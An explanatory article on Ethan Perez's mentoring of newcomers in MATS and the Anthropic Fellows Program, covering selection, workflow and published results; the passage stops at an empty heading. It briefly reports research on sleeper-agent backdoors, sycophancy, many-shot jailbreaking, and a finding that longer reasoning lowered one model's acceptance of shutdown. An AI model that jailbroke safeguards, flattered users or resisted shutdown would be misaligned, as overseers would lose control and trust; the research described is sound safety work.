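# How Ethan Perez supervises new AI safety researchers in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program

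## Who is Ethan Perez, and how did he come to supervise so many newcomers?

Ethan Perez is a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. He works on AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. He also supervises people new to the field, most of whom Anthropic does not employ. They come to him mainly through two training programs: MATS, a nonprofit that pairs newcomers with established researchers, and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which Anthropic funds. They work full-time in small teams, usually on a question that Perez or a colleague has already outlined, and aim to finish a paper within months.

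In autumn 2026, Anthropic opened its Residency, a paid research placement for senior people from other technical fields, and introduced Perez as the leader of its Alignment Science team. Older biographies describe a narrower role. *Ethan Perez*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, lists him as leader of the adversarial robustness team, which works to keep models safe when someone is trying to break them.

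According to the same profile, Perez read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a computer science undergraduate and found its argument about the long-term effects of AI compelling. He was particularly inspired by a safety proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judges who wins. He interned at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and considered leaving to start a robotics company, but instead went on to a PhD at New York University, where he wrote his thesis on fixing undesirable behavior in language models. He joined Anthropic in 2022. In his own short biography, Perez mentions that he helped develop retrieval-augmented generation, a widely used method of letting a language model draw on outside documents, and helped show that a model can be a "sleeper agent", with hidden bad behavior that survives safety training. He also mentions a 2024 best paper award for work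 on debate.

Nearly all of this work is experimental. A typical project might build a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as deceptiveness, to study how it arises and what removes it. Perez told applicants in *Aligning Language Models*, MATS's 2024 description of his group, to expect to spend about 95% of their time on coding, experiments and similar empirical work. He advised anyone who mainly wanted to do theory to apply elsewhere.

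### The two programs

MATS now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. For most of its history it called its participants "scholars". It has begun to say "fellow" too, but "scholar" is useful for telling them apart from Anthropic's fellows. The autumn 2026 program ran for ten weeks, and the winter and summer 2027 programs last about twelve. Scholars work in Berkeley or London, and some work remotely. Anyone aged 18 or over can apply, from any country, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says applicants need no earlier experience in AI safety. They apply first to a broad research area and then to "streams", each a mentor or group of mentors with a shared agenda. Applicants and mentors rank each other, and a matching process produces a single offer.

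Under its newest terms, for summer 2027, MATS gives scholars a $19,200 stipend, covers their housing, food, and travel, and provides $24,000 for compute (processor time and paid access to models). Mentors must meet with their scholars for at least an hour a week and exchange messages more often between meetings. A MATS research manager tracks the project and helps when it gets stuck. Scholars with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can then apply for an extension of six to twelve months, for which MATS pays $7,680 a month. More than 80% of those who apply get one.

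The Anthropic Fellows Program is also full-time and lasts four months. Anthropic provides roughly $15,000 a month for compute and doesn't require a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, the stipend was $3,850 a week, well over twice the MATS rate but without housing. Fellows had to know Python and already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. They could use shared offices in Berkeley or London, or work remotely from one of those countries. Fellows are not Anthropic employees and work mostly with open models and publicly available interfaces. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape the details. The program now also covers subjects beyond safety in the narrow sense. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for the January 2027 intake, including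 one on machine learning systems and one on economics and policy.

### From four engineers to a shared stream

Perez was supervising junior people before he had a PhD or a job at Anthropic. In October 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $425,800 for salaries and equipment at the Fund for Alignment Research, a new organization he led. He planned to hire and supervise four engineers to work on misalignment in language models, where a model's behavior differs from what people want. A later Open Philanthropy grant added $463,693 over 18 months.

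Two months after the first grant, Perez's *Language Model Alignment Research Internships* advertised full-time, remote research internships at $70 an hour. He expected each project to take four to eight months and end in a first-author paper at a leading conference. He wanted strong software engineers, ideally with some research experience. He suggested three projects: training language models on more factual and better-chosen text, letting them learn from richer feedback than a numerical score, and looking for tasks that show "inverse scaling", where models do worse as they get better at predicting text.

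Perez placed the advertisement because he had more projects in mind than he could carry out alone, and he made no argument in it about what the field lacked. It already described much of his later practice, in which the supervisor brings the ideas, the newcomer brings engineering skill and several months of undivided time, and a paper is the expected result. Applicants wrote to his university email address.

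The Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) introduced itself to the public in July 2022. Perez led it with three PhD candidates, Adam Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi. They wrote in *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research* that academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution or hiring process through which to get them. Meanwhile, many talented people wanted to work on AI safety but had no "stepping stone" into it. FAR would recruit, train and manage engineers and lend them to researchers, which it called "a technical team as a service". Contracts ran for six to twelve months at $50 to $100 an hour. FAR began by supporting its leaders' own four research agendas.

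Perez moved to Anthropic that same year and kept supervising outsiders. In summer 2023 he became a MATS mentor, one of five new mentors among the 15 MATS had arranged for 60 scholars. According to *4 different projects*, a 2023 funding request on the charitable grants website Manifund, he was supervising four projects with 11 full-time collaborators, eight from MATS and three from universities. The projects concerned failures caused by human feedback, debate between models, the honesty of models' written reasoning, and model organisms. The teams were short of compute, and FAR was to administer the money.

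In late 2023, Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, launched the Astra Fellowship, a similar scheme with housing, travel and a stipend. A reply to the announcement listed Perez as one of four researchers mentoring in both Astra and MATS that winter. His MATS stream continued into 2024. By then he was asking applicants how likely they were to stay on full-time after the program, and he accepted only those who said at least 25%, because a project usually needed another four to six months to finish.

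A joint stream has since replaced that separate one. In MATS's *Anthropic* stream, Perez is one of 11 mentors who share a single application and often supervise projects together. The others include Sam Bowman, who leads research on alignment and model welfare, and Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in attacks on machine learning systems. Scholars choose projects after a pitch session in the first week.

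In late 2024 Anthropic announced the Fellows Program as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, starting in March 2025. To show that the program could work, it cited about a dozen projects that its staff had completed with outside collaborators in the previous year, and named three of the resulting papers. Perez is an author of all three. Anthropic did not call the program his idea, and other staff had run such collaborations too, but his earlier supervision was clearly part of the evidence for it. By autumn 2026 more than 200 fellows had taken part.

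MATS also grew quickly. It counted 446 past participants when it invited applications for summer 2026, and 631 by that August. When it announced its first autumn program, MATS said it was moving from two cohorts a year to three in 2026.

These totals don't show how many people Perez himself has supervised, and neither he nor the programs appear to have published that number. The only head count on record is the 11 collaborators of 2023, which covers a single point in time. MATS's 631 alumni had more than 100 mentors between them, and Anthropic's 200 fellows were divided among many staff members. A career total of several dozen would fit this history, but that is a guess.

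Perez could take on so many people while working full-time because other organizations gradually took over much of the work around supervision. In 2021 he had to find the money and read the applications himself. FAR took over part of the hiring and management. MATS then supplied scholars who already had a stipend, a desk, housing and a research manager. In the Fellows Program, Constellation handles applications and interviews for Anthropic. With each step, Perez could spend more of his time on the research. MATS said in 2023 that mentors' time was the program's limiting constraint, and that mentors often had only one or two hours a week for technical discussion with scholars.

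### Why supervise outsiders at all?

Anthropic can hire experienced researchers, but its staff also spend time on people who have never written a safety paper, partly because the lab gets research it wants. When it launched the Fellows Program, Anthropic wrote that supporting technical talent, regardless of previous experience, had sped up progress on its own safety priorities. It also argued that the field needs more researchers and a wider range of perspectives, and that many capable engineers don't know how to move into safety research. These reasons are close to the two that Perez and his colleagues had given for FAR two years earlier.

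Anthropic is also open about using the program to recruit. In its 2026 application notice, the company sought people interested in working there full-time and said that a strong performance may show that a fellow would fit in. Four months of working together gives the company much longer to assess a fellow than an interview would.

MATS mentors in general report a similar mixture. Surveyed after the winter 2023–24 program, they most often named four benefits: helping new researchers, gaining experience as mentors, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. The survey did not single out Perez. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who funded compute for the 2023 projects, offers the closest thing to an outside view of Perez's case. He thought the scholars were "probably pretty junior", so much of the benefit might lie in the skills they gained, but he also gave weight to Perez's enthusiasm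 for the projects themselves.

Most of these reasons come from people who were recruiting or raising money at the time, so they had reason to make them sound good. But the arrangement makes sense even if nobody is being generous, because a mentor gets several full-time collaborators whose stipends someone else pays, and the collaborators get a way into a field that is hard to enter.

### Execution and research taste

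Perez told his 2024 applicants that his projects involved "learning to execute well on a well-scoped research project", as a first step into research. Execution means turning a chosen idea into working experiments and clear results. Research taste is a separate skill, the ability to judge before seeing results which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. MATS tries to develop taste in its scholars, and in 2023 it defined taste as good judgment about research direction and strategy, including which assumptions to question and when to abandon a line of work.

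The 2023 project on human feedback shows the difference between taste and execution. Companies commonly train models on people's judgments of which answer is better, and the resulting models can be sycophantic, repeating a user's opinions back even when the user is wrong. A researcher who has noticed this needs taste to see that it is worth spending several months finding out whether the human judgments themselves are to blame. If they are, developers will need a different training method. Execution then means building sets of questions likely to elicit flattery, running them on several models, and separating the effect of human feedback from habits the models had already learned from their original training text.

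In the 2024 stream, Perez mostly chose the projects and the newcomers carried them out. He was willing to be more flexible with people who had already led two or more machine learning projects. Scholars in the current Anthropic stream have somewhat more freedom and may pitch their own ideas, but its mentors still say they want "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". Anthropic also listed coding speed among its criteria for the first fellows.

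But employers' needs may be shifting. MATS now assesses applicants for experimental research on taste as well as technical skill. When Anthropic announced the Residency, for which Perez is a potential mentor, it wrote that as models improve, the ability to frame an agenda and "judge what is worth doing" is increasingly what matters most in AI research.

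## How does a project run from pitch to paper?

MATS projects have the most public documentation. Perez described his working norms in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), and he uses them for most of the projects he supervises outside Anthropic.

### Selection

In 2024, applicants to Perez's MATS stream answered 12 short questions and could answer seven more. One question was how likely they were, as a percentage, to want to continue full-time after the two-month program, and Perez applied his 25% minimum to the answer. Another was how excited they were to take on a project that somebody else had scoped. They also listed the programming languages they knew and roughly how many hours they had spent using each. After reviewing the answers, Perez's stream sent out a coding challenge of up to 90 minutes.

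Perez also influenced how other mentors chose scholars. At his suggestion, MATS hired CodeSignal, a company that runs programming tests, for its winter 2023–24 program. Of the accepted scholars, 40% had a perfect score on the test, compared with 15% of applicants.

Later data cast some doubt on such tests. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis, compared test scores with mentors' later ratings of their scholars in three cohorts. The scores predicted fairly well who got in, but their correlation with mentors' ratings ran from −0.18 to +0.02, where zero means no relationship. Only people who got in have ratings, and most of them had scored well, which makes any real effect of coding skill harder to see. The analysis also covers all of MATS, not just Perez's scholars. MATS (2026) still recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

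Selection has become longer since 2024. For summer 2026, the joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream, the successor to Perez's own, used a five-hour take-home engineering test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* lists six offers among the 87 people who completed it. For autumn 2026, MATS gave applicants in experimental research two tests of about 90 minutes each, which a successful applicant to the OpenAI stream describes in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. One was a coding test with a built-in AI assistant, in which applicants had to write good evaluations of a language model's output. The other tested research taste by asking applicants to read about a fictional AI-related scenario, propose explanations and rank possible follow-ups.

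### Pitches, trials and teams

In 2024, Perez proposed several projects, scholars scored their interest in each, and he matched people to projects. According to MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organizations pitched projects in one session of the late-2025 joint stream. Before submitting their preferences, scholars had about a week for derisking, which means running the smallest experiments that show whether an idea is worth a full project. MATS still describes the same procedure for the current Anthropic stream, with assignments starting in week two.

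The trial week takes a tenth of a ten-week program, but scholars can find out that an idea is dull or unworkable before they commit months to it. Mentors also get a first test of their ideas from people who have no stake in them yet.

Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, who makes the main decisions at milestones and gives feedback by default. Other supervisors can join as co-mentors, and some are as involved as the primary mentor. Perez's 2024 teams had two to four people running experiments full-time and usually a more experienced co-advisor who did hands-on work. MATS gives no team size for the newer stream.

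Few projects end with the program. In 2024, Perez expected projects to continue for four to six months afterward, for a total of six to eight months. One project from the previous year took longer. In *My MATS Summer 2023 experience*, a machine learning engineer describes joining Perez's stream in June 2023 to work on whether models' written reasoning is transparent, and staying until about March 2024, when the team submitted its paper. The current stream's description doesn't set an expectation of extra months.

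### What Perez looks for in a collaborator

Perez has published the criteria that his strong collaborators tend to meet, with a rough weight for each. Getting ideas to work quickly accounts for 70%, which he divides between speed and success. Driving the project's direction accounts for 20%.

| Weight | Criterion | An example of doing it well |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Implementation speed | Reporting, a day after discussing an idea, whether it worked |
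| 25% | Getting things to work | Working out why a method fails and fixing it between weekly meetings |
| 10% | Day-to-day direction | Proposing better next steps than Perez would have |
| 10% | High-level direction | Finding an important question and testing it without asking first |
| 5% | Clear communication | Sending results that take little time to understand |
| 5% | Other | Helping teammates and taking feedback well |

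A collaborator does very well on the first criterion, speed, when Perez struggles to keep up with their results and an hour's meeting is too short to discuss them all. Speed also includes noticing when you are going slowly and asking for help "shamelessly".

The weights are for his own kind of research, experiments on language models, and exclude interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. They also vary with a person's role. When a newcomer joins a project that Perez has scoped, Perez puts more weight on execution and less on direction, because he often sets the direction himself.

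He describes the criteria as a high bar. He began to meet some of them only after five years of research, and doesn't meet others. But he thinks most people can become good or great at them with 6 to 18 months of practice, and he recalls being bad at implementation speed six months in. If he is right, ten weeks of practice is not enough, and a scholar also needs the extension.

### The cheapest experiment first

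Perez borrows a principle from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, that researchers should reduce uncertainty as fast as possible. With language models, a single message to a chatbot can sometimes settle a question that would otherwise need a long training run. Perez estimates that careful derisking can yield at least ten times as much information per unit of time.

He therefore tries methods in a fixed order, and skips a step only for a very strong reason. Suppose a team wants to make a model stop flattering its users. It would work through these steps:

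1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models in an ordinary chat window, and improve the instructions after each kind of mistake.
2. Add between one and ten ideal answers to the prompt as examples.
3. Find a set of labeled examples and put as many as possible into the prompt.
4. Try best-of-N sampling: have the model write N answers, and let a second model pick the best.
5. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of good answers.
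6. Use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model during training for answers that score well.

The first steps take minutes or hours, and each gives some indication of whether the later ones will work. Perez suggested to the engineer in his 2023 stream that putting examples in the prompt could substitute for fine-tuning, since it shows much sooner whether training is likely to work. Best-of-N sampling, in which one model writes several answers and a second picks the best, can serve as a similar test for reinforcement learning. If the second model keeps picking answers that are merely long, the team knows its reward is faulty before training anything.

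These stand-ins can mislead, because training can produce behavior that no prompt brings out. Questions about training itself, such as whether hidden bad behavior survives it, also require the later steps, which are expensive. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, by a fellow in another stream, puts the compute budget at $1,000 per person per week, which MATS planned to double for summer 2026. A few fellows who used reinforcement learning spent $40,000 or more.

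### The overnight loop

Once a project is under way, Perez wants an experiment running almost all the time. The team starts one in the evening, reads the results in the morning, decides what to try next, writes the code and starts the next experiment that night. An eight-hour working day leaves 16 hours, so he advises keeping experiments that the team runs often to about 16 hours. He thinks longer ones are almost never worth the delay.

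After the trial week, a ten-week program has nine weeks left. A team that completes five experimental loops a week gets 45 rounds of feedback in that time, while a team that completes one a week gets nine. If the first five ideas fail, the faster team has lost one week and the slower team has lost five of its nine. Perez thinks speed matters because it is often unclear which reasonable idea will work, and the right one may be the fifth or twentieth on the list.

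Forty-five loops is the most a project could fit, however. Some runs crash, and researchers sometimes don't know what to try next. Writing a paper also takes two to four weeks or more, and newcomers are usually at the slow end. Four weeks of writing would leave time for 25 loops, although Perez expects some experiments to continue during the writing because a draft usually exposes gaps.

To fit a run into one night, a team can use a smaller model, shorten the prompt, have the model write less or test on fewer examples. Perez considers 1,000 examples safe and wouldn't go below 300 if the team wants a clean result.

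The pace could easily exhaust people. Perez writes that hard work helps a lot in this kind of research, but that many researchers burn out. He advises people to increase their hours only when it feels comfortable.

### Following many projects at once

Each project has its own Slack channel. After every full day of work, each newcomer posts what they did last, what they will do next, and what is blocking or worrying them. Perez skims these posts and doesn't always answer. They mainly help him notice when someone is stuck or spending time on the wrong thing, which he might otherwise learn only at the weekly meeting. People with two or more first-author papers can work more independently.

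Perez asks for full context in any post that needs it, because he is involved in many projects and often forgets the details of the last experiment. If a post leaves out one or two facts about how the team ran a test, he may not be able to interpret the result, and he may not see the clarification for another 12 hours.

At the weekly meeting, the newcomers present slides and end with a ranked list of what to do next. They write the list because they know the results best, and because Perez finds that people at a meeting can rank proposals more easily than they can invent them. He also asks each person to book a one-to-one conversation every four weeks, even if they have nothing to discuss, so that they can raise problems nobody would bring up in a group. The team should meet at least once more each week without him, and some teams hold a short meeting every day.

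This takes little of the supervisor's time. In 2023, Perez had four projects and 11 collaborators. If he met with each project team for an hour a week and each person for half an hour every four weeks, his scheduled meetings would take less than five and a half hours a week, compared with 11 hours if he met with each person for an hour a week.

The weak point is that newcomers have to notice and report their own problems. Perez says he may take one to seven days to respond on Slack, while two other groups of mentors in MATS's summer 2026 program promised replies within one or two days. A team that waits a week for an answer could run five overnight experiments in the wrong direction. Perez's remedy is to let collaborators book calls on his calendar whenever they like, but he says most book too few. One of his fellows in the Astra program agreed, writing in a reply to his guide that his collaborators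 "routinely underbook meetings". A newcomer may hesitate to take up a busy researcher's time, or may not realize that anything is wrong. Without these calls, Perez says, he spends a lot of effort trying, often unsuccessfully, to guess whether people are happy and where they are stuck.

Other people catch some of these problems. The co-advisor is closer to the daily work, and MATS's research managers check in every week. In *About my Job*, a former research manager in London describes half-hour meetings with each scholar to review progress, question plans and prepare for the mentor. But in MATS's winter 2023–24 survey, the median mentor said research managers added only four productive hours.

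### Slides and error bars

James Chua and John Hughes wrote a guide to the weekly slides, *Tips On Empirical Research Slides* (2025), based on what they learned as MATS scholars. Chua now works under Owain Evans, another safety researcher, and Hughes works under Perez. Because a mentor with several projects will have forgotten much of last week's discussion, they recommend using the first slide to recap what the group decided and state whether the new experiment worked. An agenda follows, with the most important results first. Each chart should come with error bars and the prompt behind it, so that people at the meeting can challenge the experiment as well as its conclusion.

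For a result that is a percentage, Chua and Hughes estimate the standard error, a measure of how much the figure would vary by chance between samples, as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the proportion and N the number of samples. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin on either side for a 95% confidence interval. Two of the bars on their example chart read 51.4% and 41.6%, a gap of 9.8 points.

If each bar comes from 100 separate samples, each standard error is about 5 points and each margin is nearly 10. A commenter on the guide recommended putting the error bar on the difference between two results, since that is what the team cares about. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 7 points. The margin is then about 14 points, so the interval around the 10-point gap runs from −4 to 24. Because the interval includes zero,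 the team can't rule out that the gap is luck.

With 1,000 samples each, the margin shrinks to about 4 points and the interval runs from roughly 5 to 14, so luck is an unlikely explanation. At 300, Perez's minimum, the margin is about 8 points, just small enough for the interval to exclude zero. A gap of 5 points would need a larger sample. Chua and Hughes point out that the formula also misses some sources of error, such as a result that depends on the exact wording of the prompt.

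Chua at first spent one or two days preparing a set of slides, up to 40% of a working week, and later about half a day. Making the slides also showed him where he needed more samples or a control. But this much preparation partly conflicts with an emphasis on speed, and the same commenter warned against spending an hour to save the audience five minutes.

### From notebook to shared code

Early experiments need little code. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, 2025) distinguishes a "de-risk" mode from an "extended project" mode. In de-risk mode, a researcher works in a notebook, a document that mixes short pieces of code with their results, and doesn't worry about tidiness. Perez does about 75% of his work in this mode. He and his colleagues used a notebook of about 50 lines for their first test of many-shot jailbreaking, which gets past a model's safeguards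 by filling the prompt with examples of bad behavior.

If the idea holds up and the project grows, the researchers move the code from notebooks into organized scripts, test it and review one another's changes. This slows them down, but a single bug can force them to repeat days or weeks of experiments. Rewriting the code also often exposes mistakes, since it is easy to run notebook cells in the wrong order.

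Newcomers used to build many of the same tools from scratch. For the MATS cohort under way in January 2025, Perez and other Anthropic mentors began sharing two code repositories, which they also made public. Safety-tooling contains common tools for sending many requests to models at once and for fine-tuning them. Safety-examples is a template with worked examples that a team can copy on its first day. Hughes and Perez thought the lack of such templates was probably slowing new researchers a lot, though they gave no measurements of the time saved.

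### What coding agents change

Perez doesn't appear to have published a newer version of his criteria or norms, and the tools have changed a lot since he wrote them. In January 2025 he and Hughes considered an AI-assisted code editor essential, but Devin, an agent meant to complete programming tasks alone, cost $500 a month and got stuck on routine problems. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, describes how Claude trained models by itself to do better on public tests for failures such as deception and flattery.

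This probably makes a person's own coding speed less valuable than the 45% weight suggests, because someone can now run many experiments quickly by directing agents well. The overnight loop may also change, since it depends on a person being awake to read the results. An agent that can read them and start a sensible follow-up could fit several rounds into one night. The newcomer would then have more results to check each morning, and Perez would still have about an hour a week to discuss them.

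## What has this way of mentoring produced?

Perez expects each project to end in a paper, so papers are the obvious results to look at. Author lists don't show who supervised whom, but some papers include notes on what each author did, which confirm Perez's part in a debate project with MATS scholars and a later project with Anthropic fellows.

### Debate between models

One of the four projects Perez was supervising in 2023 tested debate, the safety proposal that had inspired him as a student. People may one day have to check the work of models that know much more than they do. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) imitated that situation by hiding information from the judge.

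Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, a person or another model, saw three rounds of argument and any quotations that a program had checked against the text, but not the story itself. For comparison, the team tried a single adviser, which argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

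| What the judge had | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

The team then made the models more persuasive with best-of-N sampling, choosing the most convincing of up to 16 versions of each argument. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent. But a more persuasive single adviser made the judges less accurate.

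This is good evidence for debate in a narrow setting. The judges' only disadvantage was that they didn't have the story. A future model might reason better than its judge, and checked quotations wouldn't fix that. Khan and colleagues also point out that without checked quotations, a debater could invent a different story.

Akbir Khan, of University College London, led the paper's ten authors. John Hughes ran the experiments on models and Dan Valentine ran the ones with people, and MATS funded both for part of the project. Perez was one of six advisers and, according to the contributions note, "generated a tremendous amount of experimental ideas". Hughes had joined MATS in summer 2023 and the paper came out in February 2024, so the work took roughly the six to eight months that Perez tells scholars to expect. It won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

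It was also a large project for newcomers. The team collected 6,476 human judgments, which took annotators more than a thousand hours. Anthropic, OpenAI and FAR provided funding or model access.

### When longer reasoning makes a model worse

Perez's 2021 internship advertisement proposed looking for inverse scaling, where models get worse at a task as they improve in general. Four years later, a group of fellows looked for the same pattern in "test-time compute", the amount of reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer, although more reasoning usually helps.

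In the simplest task, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, then given several irrelevant statements about probability and asked to count the fruit. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Putting 8 or 16 solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

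The fellows measured the effect in two ways. They asked models for more or less reasoning, and they also let models reason freely, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. On the counting task with five distractions, when DeepSeek's R1 reasoned freely, its accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. That drop did not appear when the fellows set the amount of reasoning, so R1 may have written more because its reasoning had already gone wrong. Claude Opus 4 got worse under both methods, which is stronger evidence that the extra reasoning itself lowered accuracy.

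The most striking safety result came from questions about being shut down. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3. This was one of 15 safety tests, and Gema and colleagues discussed it in detail because its pattern was clear. Results on most of the others were flat or noisy. Performance on standard arithmetic tests did not decline, so the paper establishes that such failures exist but gives little evidence of how common they are in ordinary use.

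According to the paper's author notes, Aryo Pradipta Gema led the project, developed the tasks, ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the paper. Two other fellows ran some of the experiments, and three more contributed ideas, feedback or writing. Perez "oversaw the project" and gave detailed guidance on its direction, experiments, results and writing. The paper appeared in July 2025, four months after the fellowship's pilot was due to start. The grades task must have been built in about three months, because its dataset only went online in April.

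### The same fellows' next paper

Gema and Alexander Hägele, the second author, continued with a related question. If a model fails more often when it reasons for longer, does it keep making the same mistake or a different one each time? A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal is a different danger from one that behaves erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by asking models each question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

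Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures follow no pattern.

A model can improve and still become more incoherent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its error is 0.40, of which 25% is variance. If a larger model has a squared bias and a variance of 0.05 each, its error is only 0.10, but 50% of that is variance.

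In every setting Hägele and colleagues tested, failures were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Model size had mixed effects. Larger models in one family were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, since nearly all the tasks had a known right answer. They acknowledge that bias, meaning consistent error, could dominate where developers train a model toward a badly specified goal, which is the case that worries many safety researchers most.

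Perez is a co-author, but he probably didn't direct this project alone. The theory came from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another Anthropic researcher, who is the paper's last author and one of its two corresponding authors. The project was still a step forward for the fellows. Hägele helped with experiments and plots on the first paper and was first author of the second.

### How many fellows publish or join Anthropic?

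No publication or hiring rate for Perez's own scholars and fellows appears to be public. Anthropic has published figures for the whole Fellows Program, and they seem to have fallen during 2026.

| Date | Publications | Jobs at Anthropic | Who the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and March 2026 | Over 80% "produced papers" | Over 40% received a full-time offer | "Previous cohorts" |
| July 2026 | Over 80% "produced papers" | Not given | One earlier cohort |
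| Autumn 2026 | Over 65% have published work | Over 35% joined full-time | More than 200 fellows since early 2025; for jobs, past cohorts |

The figures in the first row come from application notices, and Anthropic was still using them in March. By July, a copy of the program description posted by the University of Chicago attributed the 80% to a single cohort. According to a third-party summary of an earlier Anthropic announcement, this was the first cohort. Anthropic had planned for it to last six months, compared with four for later fellows, and to have 10 to 15 people. In a group of 15, each person would change the percentage by almost seven points.

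Recent fellows have also had less time to publish. Anyone who started in July 2026 was probably still working on a project when Anthropic released the autumn figures. If 80% of fellows eventually publish, and 150 of the 200 have had long enough to do so, then 120 of those 150 have published. If 10 of the 50 newest fellows have also published, the total is 130, or 65%, without any decline in quality.

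MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and found a similar pattern. Among respondents whose latest cohort was the seventh or its extension, 22 of 30 reported a publication. Among those whose latest was the eighth, which had just finished its main program, 12 of 33 did. The groups are small, and the analysis counted missing answers as "no", but a delay between research and publication would produce this kind of drop.

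The change in wording also matters because fellows can turn down offers. If 40 fellows in 100 get offers and five decline, 35 join. But it is uncertain how much of the fall this explains, because according to the third-party summary, 40% of the first cohort joined. The change in wording could either raise or lower the publication figure. "Published work" may leave out a finished paper that nobody has released, but it may also cover more than papers, since Anthropic's examples include Petri, a software tool for testing models.

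So the lower figures don't show whether the program got worse. To settle that, Anthropic would have to publish results for each cohort measured after the same number of months.

Co-authorship also complicates the rates. Six fellows are authors on the inverse scaling paper, but Gema did most of the work. If Anthropic counts every author, that one paper would account for 40% of a cohort of 15.

Mentors other than Perez supervised the program's best-known work. He was one of 15 potential mentors named in January 2026, and he mentored none of the three past projects that Anthropic highlighted in the same notice. One of those projects was on "subliminal learning", in which a model passes on traits through unrelated data.

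### Where the people went

Hughes is the clearest case of a newcomer who stayed and began helping others. The debate paper lists his affiliations as MATS and Speechmatics, a speech recognition company. After MATS he became an independent researcher working with Perez. He co-wrote the guides and built much of the shared code that later scholars use. Gema and colleagues cite that code and thank him for technical discussions, help that a count of papers would miss.

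Hughes is not among the 11 mentors of the current Anthropic stream, however, and no public source confirms that any of Perez's former scholars has become a formal mentor in either program. Nina Panickssery went from MATS scholar to Anthropic researcher and is now a potential mentor for fellows, but MATS lists Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, as her mentor. Her career shows that scholars can move into mentoring, but it isn't a result of Perez's supervision.

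MATS doesn't give percentages, but it says that scholars across the joint stream often go on to long-term jobs at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI, and that their extended projects usually lead to a first-author or joint first-author paper.

When MATS asked its alumni what had helped them, the most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), and a mentor's reference (21). These answers cover all of MATS, not just Perez's mentees. They suggest that a well-known mentor can help someone's career by vouching for them as well as by teaching them.

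### What the output can't show

The new researchers Perez supervises might have done well without him. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and the joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream could choose from the roughly 600 who reached the final stage. The stream looks for people who run experiments quickly, so if those it picks then produce papers quickly, that is partly a result of selection.

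The newcomers get a lot besides mentoring. Under the 2026 terms, a fellow receives about $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 in compute over four months, usually along with a project idea from someone who knows the field well. With that support, a capable engineer might write a decent paper under a much less involved supervisor. Even in the debate project, where Perez supplied many of the ideas, his contribution is hard to separate from those of the five other advisers.

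The nearest thing to a comparison is what participants believe would have happened without the program. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 78% of respondents thought they would "possibly" or "probably" never have published their work without MATS. Only 8% said MATS had made the work much better. People who enjoyed a program may overestimate what it did for them, and the 78% includes those who said only "possibly". The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, which takes far less work than a conference paper.

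MATS could run a better test with its summer 2026 applicants. It made about 120 offers and put another 63 or so people on a waiting list. Many of those 63 were probably about as able as the people who just got in, since application data predict mentors' later ratings poorly. After two years, MATS could compare what the two groups have published and where they work. This would still measure the effect of MATS as a whole, and some of the 63 will find another program. Isolating the effect of Perez's method would require randomly assigning similar scholars to different styles of supervision, which would be hard to do while letting scholars and mentors choose each other.

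## Does it teach people to choose good problems?

Newcomers can write good papers on problems that someone else chose, so their papers are weak evidence that they have learned to choose good problems themselves. Perez and the other mentors do most of the choosing that newcomers see, and Perez has explained how he does it.

### How Perez picks projects

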